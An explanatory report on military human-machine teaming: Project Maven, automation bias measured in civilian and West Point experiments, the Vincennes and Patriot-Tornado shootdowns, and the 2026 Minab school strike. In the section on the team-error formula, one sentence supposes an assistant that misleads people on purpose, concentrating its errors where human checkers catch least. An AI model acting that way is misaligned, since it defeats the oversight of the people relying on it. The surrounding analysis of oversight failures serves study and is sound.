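# Security risks from human-machine teaming and how government threat assessments are made

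## What human-machine teams and threat assessments are

A human-machine team consists of people and an automated system that share a task, each depending on the other's output. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and security services now do a good deal of their work this way. A fighter pilot flies with several drone escorts, which scout ahead, jam radars or draw fire. An intelligence analyst has a chatbot summarise a few hundred reports and then edits the summary. A targeting cell (the officers who choose what a force will strike) works through a list of possible targets that software has compiled from satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. That software is a decision-support system, which gives a person information or a recommendation that the person may accept or reject.

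A threat assessment is an official judgement of who or what may cause harm, how, and how likely that harm is. Governments wrote them long before this software existed, mostly about hostile states and armed groups. They now also cover AI, both as something an enemy may use and as a source of danger in a state's own forces.

### Tools, teams and autonomous systems

Specialists disagree about when a person using a machine counts as a human-machine team. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide from the British defence think tank RUSI and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US nonprofit, defines a team by a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both human and machine. Artillery has no such loop, because a gun crew can predict what the gun will do and the gun produces no information of its own that the crew must take into account. A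 drone that classifies objects by itself has such a loop, because the crew's orders limit where it flies and its classifications alter what the crew does next. Full autonomy is at the opposite extreme from artillery, since people design and start the system and then play no further part.

Kaushal and colleagues reserve "teaming" for tasks in physical space and use "collaboration" for mental work, which would put the pilot in one class and the analyst in the other. Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, favor one broad term for both because people mostly deal with algorithms that have no physical form. Their definition requires only people, a machine with some freedom to make decisions, an interaction between them, and an interface for that interaction.

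The British defence ministry describes human-machine teaming as the effective integration of people, AI and robotics. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) consider this far too loose in *What, Why and When?*, a study from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, and see a "definitional crisis" in the field. In their view, a real team passes tasks back and forth as the situation changes, communicates in both directions, and works from a shared mental model, meaning that each member has a compatible picture of the job and of the other's role in it. When a drone operator's image-recognition software spots a tank, which artillery then destroys, the ministry's description applies, but Rickli and colleagues still consider the software a tool. They place drone escorts closer to a true team, but still short of one.

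The broad meaning of "team" is more useful for questions of security, even though people do use the word carelessly. A person who relies on a machine's wrong answer is misled whether or not the machine would pass for a colleague.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) takes a more practical, engineering approach, starting from what each party cannot do alone or could do better with help. In its example, a guide dog leads a blind person, which creates a new need for the person to control where the dog goes. Similarly, a military headquarters that cannot watch all its drone video brings in software to sort it, and then needs a way to check the sorting.

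To manage such dependencies, Johnson and colleagues ask for three properties, and they ask them of the people as well as the machine:

- Observability: each party can see the other's relevant status, and what the other knows of the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability: each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on them when planning its own.
- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

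The aim is to have enough of each for the job, since too much information can be as harmful as too little. Johnson and colleagues describe a science team that had trouble with a robot working in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to work out what had gone wrong.

The three military examples fall short on these properties in different ways. The pilot can see and redirect the escorts only while the radio link holds, so jamming removes both observability and directability. A chatbot is very easy to direct, but the analyst may not be able to tell which reports a sentence in the summary is based on, and the same request may produce a different summary tomorrow. In the targeting cell, a confidence score beside a target helps little if the officer cannot open the evidence behind it.

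### In, on and out of the loop

Another common way to sort these systems is by how much control a person has over each action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve every action. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop it.

One team can mix these arrangements. A drone escort might hold formation unsupervised, choose a route while the pilot watches, and fire only when the pilot gives the order. Saying that a weapon "has a human in the loop" is therefore not very informative without saying which decision the human makes. The label also describes a procedure without indicating how long the person has to decide, what the person can see, or how often the person has refused.

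### From drone video to language models

The best-known military example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017 to flag objects in drone footage for human analysts. It used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Google, an early contractor, did not renew its contract after employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. The project grew into Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources on one screen and lets officers approve, reject and rank targets.

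Maven has spread quickly. A 2024 contract extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By 2025 the system included general-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots. That July the Pentagon also gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. US forces used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, a Pentagon official said (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). NATO has bought a version, and Poland signed for its own in November (Adamowski 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

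Rickli and colleagues ranked Maven between a tool and a collaborator based on its object detection. The current version also recommends which aircraft and munitions to use against a target, which moves it somewhat closer to a collaborator, though an officer still makes the decision.

How much judgment a person can exercise in approving a target depends partly on the time available. According to press reports, Maven produced fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, about 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after language models were added. A single officer approving 5,000 targets around the clock would have seventeen seconds for each. With twenty officers on duty at all hours, each target would get just under six minutes. Both arrangements keep a human in the loop, but only the second leaves time to open another image. Such haste also leaves room for automation bias, the habit of following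 a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief crediting Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. One system is easier to learn and fund than ten, but a fault or an intruder in it reaches more people at once. Officers may also no longer have a separate system whose conflicting results would have shown them that something was wrong.

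### The case for teaming

The first reason advocates give for human-machine teams is that sensors now collect far more data than people can examine. Kaushal and colleagues give the example of low-frequency sonar, which can detect submarines at very long range but produces so many false alarms that crews cannot use it without other data. Machine learning might sift the alarms, and the navy would need to change only the software. Their second reason is speed. Ukrainian gunners use a program called GIS Arta, which distributes requests for fire among many guns much faster than the traditional process does.

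Staff are also scarce. Kaushal and colleagues expect smaller units to do their own planning and coordination if software takes over part of the work that now needs a large headquarters. A US research programme, OFFSET, aimed to let a small infantry team control up to 250 air and ground vehicles. Machines can also go where commanders would rather not send people. Nurkin and Siegel add that cheap drones flying ahead of a crewed aircraft extend its reach and make an enemy use up missiles on them. They conclude that modern militaries must adopt teaming or risk losing their edge to competitors that do.

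Both groups add qualifications. Kaushal and colleagues expect no lasting Western lead over China in the technology. They doubt that needing fewer operators necessarily means a smaller army, since people still have to repair and supply the machines. More digital systems also give an enemy more places to break in. And if a few operators come to control much of a force, they become the most valuable targets, and an enemy might kill them in their barracks, far from any battle. Nurkin and Siegel, writing a few months after the release of GPT-4, judged heavy reliance on language models premature because their output included fabricated information. They recommended experiments instead, but armed forces have since gone well beyond experiments.

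The positive case is stated more confidently than its evidence supports. Both reports drew on workshops with officials and specialists between November 2022 and June 2023. Workshops are a reasonable way to learn what practitioners hope for, but establishing that a person and a machine together will outperform the better of the two working alone requires controlled trials.

### Threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk

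Suppose an enemy builds plywood missile launchers to fool the image classifier in a targeting cell. The threat, meaning who or what may cause harm, is the enemy unit that builds them. The vulnerability is the weakness that unit would exploit, which is that the classifier labels the decoys as real launchers and perhaps also that officers have no time to check its output. The consequence is the harm that would follow, which is one wasted missile if the decoy stands in an empty field or dead civilians if it stands beside an apartment block. Risk combines threat, vulnerability and consequence into how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. If the enemy has no such unit, or if plywood does not fool the classifier, this particular risk disappears, however bad the consequence would have been.

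Threat assessments deal mainly with what adversaries intend and are able to do. The most prominent public one is the Annual Threat Assessment of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. ODNI's National Intelligence Council prepares the document with all of those agencies, and ODNI (2026) says its purpose is to provide strategic warning and keep Congress and the public informed. Gabbard (2026), who presented the current edition to the Senate as director of national intelligence, said that the law requires it and that it gives the assessment of the whole intelligence community. ODNI's announcement, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), lists the president, the cabinet, other policymakers and service members as the assessment's users.

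AI is more prominent in the 2026 edition than in the previous two. The agencies noted that combatants in recent conflicts had used AI to influence targeting and speed up decisions, which they called a significant shift in modern warfare. They also warned of the dangers of autonomy in weapons, which apply to a country's own forces as well as to others. But Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found no meaningful mention of AI in disinformation or election interference, which officials had discussed often in 2024. The activity had not stopped, and European officials were still warning about it that same week. Defense One mentioned the omission alongside the administration's dismantling of efforts against misinformation. An official assessment may therefore omit a threat for reasons other than the evidence.

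### Three ways a team bears on security

A human-machine team can matter to security because it fails on its own, an enemy attacks it, or an enemy has one too. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) divided AI risks in almost the same way in its 2024 guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks* lists the categories as attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation.

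The enemy's team can be non-military. In her Senate testimony, Gabbard described an extortion operation from the previous August in which the perpetrators used an AI tool against governments, health care and emergency services. In such a case, the machine may be working as its users intend, and the harm comes from what it lets them do. An enemy who attacks a team, by contrast, tries to make it work badly, for example by feeding it false data or cutting the link between pilot and drone.

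A system can fail without being attacked, through poor maintenance or because a model breaks down in unfamiliar conditions. DHS also put over-reliance and under-reliance on AI in this category, according to Hogan Lovells' *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure*. The department therefore counted a person's misplaced trust as a fault in the system's implementation. That seems right, because the officers and the software produce the target list together, and a test of the software alone would miss errors in how the officers rely on it.

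An attack differs from an accident in that somebody intends it. DHS's *Mitigating AI Risk* uses a definition of safety from the US standards agency NIST, under which a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". An attacker tries to find conditions that nobody defined. If a classifier mislabels one vehicle in a hundred during tests, that figure is a fair guide to accidents in similar surroundings but a poor guide to attacks, because the enemy will look for the kind of vehicle it mislabels and build more of them.

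Officials do not always classify supply chain risks the same way. DHS put supply chain weaknesses under design and implementation, while the US Department of Energy made supply chain compromise a separate category, as Dark Reading's *Feds* reported. Both choices are defensible, because a faulty update may result from a supplier's carelessness or from an intruder who altered it before it shipped. Officers whose screen shows the wrong building cannot tell from the screen which happened.

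## Trusting the machine too much or too little

An officer who approves a strike on a school bus because software labelled it a missile launcher shows automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, leads officers to dismiss a correct alert about a real launcher because it came from software.

Automation bias takes two forms. Approving the strike on the bus is an error of commission, because the officer acts on wrong advice. An error of omission occurs when the officer fails to act because the software gives no advice. For example, the software misses a launcher in a drone video, and the officer moves on because nothing has a box drawn around it. Omissions are much harder to study because nobody keeps a record of unopened images.

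Algorithm aversion can persist even when people have evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are. It gets less attention than automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, suggest that this is partly because AI errors tend to look plausible, and partly because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. But failing to spot a launcher can lead to as many deaths as choosing the wrong target.

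The goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its actual accuracy warrants. This is hard because people change how they check a machine as it improves.

### Why people check accurate machines less

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues, who cite the review, call this paradoxical. One explanation is that checking takes effort and finds nothing when the machine is right. If software is wrong once in ten targets, an officer who checks a hundred a day will find about ten errors daily. If it is wrong once in five hundred, the same officer will find about one error every five days, and will learn in between that opening the images is mostly a waste of time.

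Empty warnings can have the same effect. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece in Military Times, describes a radiation-therapy machine that often halted with badly explained error messages. Operators had to press a key to continue, and some did this dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted the machine several times and gave the patient repeated overdoses. A person had confirmed every dose, but confirmation no longer meant that anyone had looked into the error.

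An officer with a very reliable machine and a long queue should probably spend less time checking each item. Checking less becomes automation bias when the officer cuts back further than the machine's accuracy justifies. Simple arithmetic helps show where that happens.

### When a human check reduces errors

Suppose a machine sorts vehicles into launchers and other vehicles, and a person may overturn each result. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person catches, and r the share of its correct outputs that the person overturns. Not flagging a vehicle counts as an output, so a launcher that the machine overlooks is one of its errors.

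The team can end up wrong in two ways. The machine errs and the person misses it, which happens at a rate of e(1 − c). Or the machine is right and the person overturns it, which happens at a rate of (1 − e)r. Adding them gives:

team error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

Without the person, the error rate would be e. The person therefore helps only if they correct more errors than they introduce, which means e·c must be greater than (1 − e)r.

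A mediocre machine with e = 0.10 gets 100 out of 1,000 vehicles wrong. An officer who catches half of its errors (c = 0.5) fixes 50 of them. If the officer also wrongly overturns 2% of the machine's correct outputs (r = 0.02), that spoils 18 of the 900 correct results. That leaves 68 errors, or 6.8%, which is clearly better than the machine's 10%.

In another case, the machine is much better, with e = 0.02. The officer has grown used to it being right and catches only a tenth of its errors (c = 0.1), while r stays at 0.02. Of 1,000 vehicles, the machine gets 20 wrong. The officer fixes 2 of these but spoils about 20 of the 980 correct results. The team makes about 38 errors, or 3.8%, nearly twice as many as the machine would make alone.

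Most of the damage comes from r, the rate at which the officer wrongly overturns correct outputs, rather than from laziness about catching errors. Even if the officer caught half of the errors, the team's error rate would be just under 3%, which is still worse than the machine's 2%. With r at 0.02, the officer would have to catch more than 98% of the errors to improve on the machine alone. An officer who catches only a tenth of the errors could still help slightly if they wrongly overturned no more than about two correct outputs in a thousand. As machines improve, a small amount of unwarranted distrust becomes harmful because there are so many correct outputs to overturn.

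The formula counts every error as equally bad, but nobody judges targeting errors that way. Suppose the better machine's 1,000 outputs are all proposed strikes, and the officer stops 2 wrongful strikes but cancels about 20 valid ones. The team makes more errors in total, but the officer is still worth having if a wrongful strike is more than ten times as bad as a missed opportunity. Many people would accept about 20 missed opportunities to prevent 2 wrongful strikes.

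With more than two possible answers, a person can also catch an error but replace it with a different wrong answer. The three quantities also change with the time available, the quality of the images and the person's experience with the machine. An assistant that misled people on purpose would concentrate its errors where c is lowest. The numbers above are invented for illustration. Better ones would come from measuring c and r for soldiers using military systems, which researchers have only partly done.

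### Nine thousand civilians and an aircraft quiz

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

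Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on the machine to rise and then fall with a person's background in AI, which they measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would be overconfident in it, and people who know a lot would have learned its limits. The results fit this pattern. After advice from the algorithm, people with the least background changed their answer 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a middling background and dropped to 16% for those with the most.

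People also switched answers more often if the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and less often if they had done well in the practice rounds. Those with a perfect practice score followed the algorithm's advice to change their answer 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice picture wrong.

However, some of the people who switched were correcting a mistake rather than showing automation bias, because the experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random. The curve also does not explain why switching 20% of the time should count as aversion at one end when switching 16% of the time counts as good judgment at the other. Horowitz and Kahn do have some evidence for part of their theory, but only among people who had done badly in practice. In that group, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's advice, with accuracy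 rising from around 50% to nearly 70%.

### West Point cadets

The people in that experiment were not soldiers, which is an obvious objection to it. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

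Each participant learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Participants practised on five pictures with feedback, then judged ten test pictures, five easier and five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In the hardest pictures, one of the three features was completely hidden.

The experiment had nine conditions. In eight of them, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation, and then confirmed or changed their answer. The recommendation was either correct or incorrect and came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. This adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing". In the ninth, participants received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

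Kahn and colleagues measured bias and aversion using only the easier pictures shown with advice from the algorithm, where participants could see enough to check the advice. They counted switching to an incorrect recommendation as automation bias and failing to follow a correct one as algorithm aversion.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer, all advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
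| Changed answer, adviser extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, adviser still being tested | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Automation bias | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Algorithm aversion | 45.1% | 44.4% |

(Elsewhere in the paper the overall switching rates appear as 23% and 14%. Cadets switched less on either count.)

Cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. They also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be, which the civilians hardly did. Neither group cared much whether the advice came from a human or a machine. The cadets found AI more exciting than the civilians did, but they were also more worried about its dangers and less inclined to think it more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are better calibrated, possibly because of their military education and exposure to AI.

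### Are cadets better calibrated?

The aversion figures are probably misleading, because their totals seem to include every easier trial with algorithmic advice, even when the advice was wrong or the participant already agreed with it. With 702 civilians, five easier pictures each and four of the nine conditions involving the algorithm, one would expect about 1,560 such trials, close to the reported 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 524, and the reported total is 516.

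If about half of the civilians' trials had correct advice, there were roughly 800 such trials, and Kahn and colleagues count 718 of them as aversion. It is hard to believe that people rejected correct advice on an easy picture in nine in ten of these trials. Far more likely, many of them agreed with the machine because they had already given the right answer, and saw no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer, but they still conclude that participants were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The figures do not seem to support that conclusion, and they cannot serve as estimates of r either.

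The automation bias result holds up better. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the algorithm's advice was wrong, civilians followed it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. If anything, these figures understate the gap, because only someone who starts with a right answer can switch to a wrong one, and the cadets probably started with more right answers. If practice scores are a fair guide, about a third of the initially correct civilians switched after wrong advice, compared with about a ninth of the initially correct cadets.

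The practice scores also suggest another explanation, that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft but may have been no better than anyone else at judging AI. There were only two possible answers, so the civilians' 52% is about chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to defer to an algorithm that may be more accurate, while a cadet who can see that the wing tips are wrong has good reason to reject its answer.

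Kahn and colleagues did adjust for practice scores, along with age, sex, attitudes to AI and AI background, and the cadets still made fewer errors. This helps, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill. The same analysis also found no significant effect of AI background, which is awkward for the idea that education about AI explains the result. (The analysis looked for a straight-line effect, so it could have missed a rise and fall like the one in the earlier experiment.)

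The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, with ChatGPT released in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the pictures, but the participants were also reacting to the words "AI algorithm", which meant something rather different to a 22-year-old in 2025. The civilians also came from nine countries and were mostly women, while the cadets were mostly men at one American institution. The cadets were invited by their course director and may simply have tried harder.

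The experiment cannot show that the cadets' trust was "calibrated". That would require varying the machine's actual accuracy and checking whether people's reliance changed with it, but the experiment varied only the description. The "extensively tested" adviser was set up to be wrong as often as the untested one. Cadets who trusted it more were responding sensibly to what the survey told them, which is a good sign, but they were not tracking a real difference in accuracy.

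Finally, participants took a twelve-minute survey without the fatigue, gunfire or pressure from superiors they might face in combat. The design could not capture errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. The advice was a one-line label rather than a chatbot's response, although Defense One (2026) described the cadets' errors as trusting "a mistaken chatbot". A fluent assistant that argues for its answer might well be harder to resist.

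In one simple task, a group of future officers was less easily misled than a group of young civilians. This counts against the idea that soldiers are bound to defer to machines, but it does not yet show that teaching people about AI protects them.

### A correct display ignored: USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, the Los Angeles Times reported. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracking, displays and weapons control. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the system had worked as designed and that its data were accurate, but the crew was wrong about the aircraft.

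The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft, while Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian boats. An operator queried the airliner's transponder, the device that sends an identifying code. He left the query fixed on the airfield for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had moved away, and picked up a military code. The inquiry found that this code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the operator attached it to the airliner. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter, although the main Aegis system held only the airliner's civilian code.

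From then on the crew saw what they expected to see. A petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and was shouting by the end. Several others later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The ship's recordings show the airliner climbing steadily past 12,000 feet. It fell through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit. Navy medical specialists called this kind of mistake "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit a story they already believe.

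The officer advising the captain on air defence had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but did not look at it. He told investigators that the data had meant nothing to him because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable. The captain was watching the boats on a large shared display, which could not show altitude in real time. He had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

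Specialists often use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, but the crew also trusted the machine too much. Their first mistake was to believe a machine reading that belonged to another aircraft. They also gave too little weight to the correct altitude and speed that Aegis supplied, from which a person might have drawn the right conclusion. Kahn and colleagues go too far when they write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

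The reviewing officers also disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe thought the error was unlikely to have decided the outcome, given everything else that pointed to an attack. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. The investigating officer believed a captain relying only on the system's data might not have fired.

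### A wrong label accepted: the Tornado

On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, the crew of a US Patriot battery trusted its software too much and shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar and would have been aimed at the battery itself. The crew accepted the classification and fired.

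The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing faults. The software's criteria for such a missile covered many models from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the pilot and navigator no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification method. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture.

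The crew had about a minute. The board of inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The crew followed their rules of engagement. It seems harsh to call this a personal bias when they did what the Army had taught them. Kahn and colleagues similarly place the fault higher up when an organisation orders its people to trust software more than it deserves.

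A low overall error rate would not have protected the Tornado. Suppose that software wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 500 as a missile. If 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past and the enemy fires one missile, the software will raise about three missile alarms, two of them false. It will be right 99.8% of the time, but about two-thirds of its missile alarms will be false. A crew with a missile alarm on the screen needs to know how often such alarms are false in that place and that week.

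The Tornado was one of two allied aircraft hit in 11 Patriot launches in 2003, according to Breaking Defense, a trade publication. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* recounts that the Army general who asked for a study of the incidents worried about "unwarranted trust in automation". John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who spent decades on Patriot, concluded that an automatic system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. In the formula, c was close to zero for this kind of error, and the crew added little beyond a short delay.

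A rule of "trust the data" would probably have helped the passengers of Flight 655, but it contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis. They see the organisation itself as a source of bias, because similar technology can be used well or badly depending on doctrine, training and certification. CSET's summary of the brief adds that efforts to reduce the bias can succeed, though mishaps remain possible.

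### Training

Governments mostly ask for training. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel well enough to understand what their systems can and cannot do and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This aim is sensible, but it addresses only excessive trust. Training that only teaches suspicion may raise both c and r, and with a very accurate machine the rise in r can easily do more harm than the rise in c does good.

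After 2003 the Army put Hawley (2017) in charge of its internal efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course that Army-sponsored researchers later built to give less experienced launch crews practice in complex decisions about when to fire. The course addresses a gap in training, since the crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to recognise threats but not false alarms. Still, crews' good performance at a desk does not show that they would perform well in the middle of the night when a missile appears to be inbound.

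The cadet experiment is encouraging but weak evidence for training, because the training was not assigned at random. West Point could run a better test without much difficulty. It could give a random half of a course a few hours of practice with a system that sometimes fails, give the other half the ordinary syllabus, and compare how often each group follows wrong advice and overturns correct advice. The researchers would need to record whether each participant's first answer matched the machine's, so that they did not count agreement as aversion.

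### Interfaces and procedures

Better display design can help when telling operators to be careful does not. After the Vincennes inquiry, Crowe recommended that the Navy look at using the large display to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and that it separate vital data from other data so that commanders would not have to look back and forth between screens. During a gunfight, an officer is more likely to notice an arrow beside the aircraft's track than to look for a number on another console.

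People also need something to check the machine against. The Patriot crew had little to go on besides the software's label and the lack of a transponder reply. Telling them to be more sceptical would have helped little without the codes and data link they lacked. A review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, found that the most effective designs prompt people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations are less reliable, because both simplistic and mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

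Another option is to have the person answer before seeing the machine's answer, as in both aircraft experiments. This ensures that the person makes at least one judgment without the machine's influence. It also takes time, and people may stick to their first answer when the machine is right. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell from them whether the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. A compulsory pause involves a similar trade-off. It would probably have saved the Tornado, but against a real anti-radiation missile, the delay could have killed the battery crew.

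Whatever the design, somebody has to test the people and the machine together. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that armed forces should focus on how well a model suits the people using it rather than on its reliability. Joint Activity Testing measures how people perform when the AI's output is good, mediocre and poor, since a test that used only good output would miss how they respond to its mistakes. Its developers report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers) that AI help made people slightly better or much worse, and that experts often struggled to recognise and recover from the AI's mistakes.

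A targeting cell could measure c and r by slipping items with known answers into training queues, some with the machine's output correct and some with it wrong. The errors would have to be rare, because officers who expect an error in every ten items will check more carefully than they do on an ordinary day, so the tests would have to be long. An officer who wrongly overturns two correct outputs in a thousand would usually make no such mistake in a test of a hundred items, so a reliable estimate of r for a very accurate machine needs thousands of items, done at the speed of real work.

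## How wrong information passes through a human-machine chain

The cadets in the aircraft experiment could look at the aircraft themselves, but an officer in a headquarters usually works from a claim that several people and programs have already handled. A satellite or an informant supplies information, a database stores it or a chatbot summarises it, an analyst uses it to write a report or build a target file, a commander approves an action, and a crew carries it out.

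Every step except the last has a serious check. Whoever collects the information can record doubts about it. A database can display the age of an entry. The analyst can go back to the original source, and the commander can order target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. A ship's crew launching a cruise missile at distant coordinates can do very little, because they cannot see what is there. Most of these checks are easy to skip because the information can pass to the next step without them.

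In the 2026 war with Iran, a wrong database entry led to a missile strike on a school, and a chatbot's mistake nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a US Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that labelled the school as a military target.

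The US government has been slow to say so itself. President Trump first blamed Iran. According to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, a general from outside CENTCOM submitted an investigation report in April, but CENTCOM was still holding it in July. In mid-October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cited Bloomberg reporting that the defence secretary's advisers would withhold the findings until after 3 November at the earliest. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may work for agencies with an interest in who is blamed.

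Reports differ on how many people the strike killed. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students died, Reuters (2026) reported. Iranian officials told the New York Times that at least 175 people died, most of them children, and Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the conflict research group identified 157 of the dead by name. They were 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

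The people Airwars could not name cannot alone explain the gap between the tolls of 157 and 182, because Airwars named 20 more adults than state media counted. At least one of the two breakdowns must be wrong, and the named list is better supported.

### The analyst's note and the database

The error began years before the war. According to the New York Times, a fence went up between 2013 and 2016 that separated the school from the base. Satellite images also show that the watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted the walls blue and pink and marked out a sports field on the asphalt.

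An intelligence analyst noticed and flagged changes at the site in 2019. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

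That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked the DIA, which oversees MIDB and MARS, about the flaws, a spokesperson referred in general terms to its analysts' thorough work.

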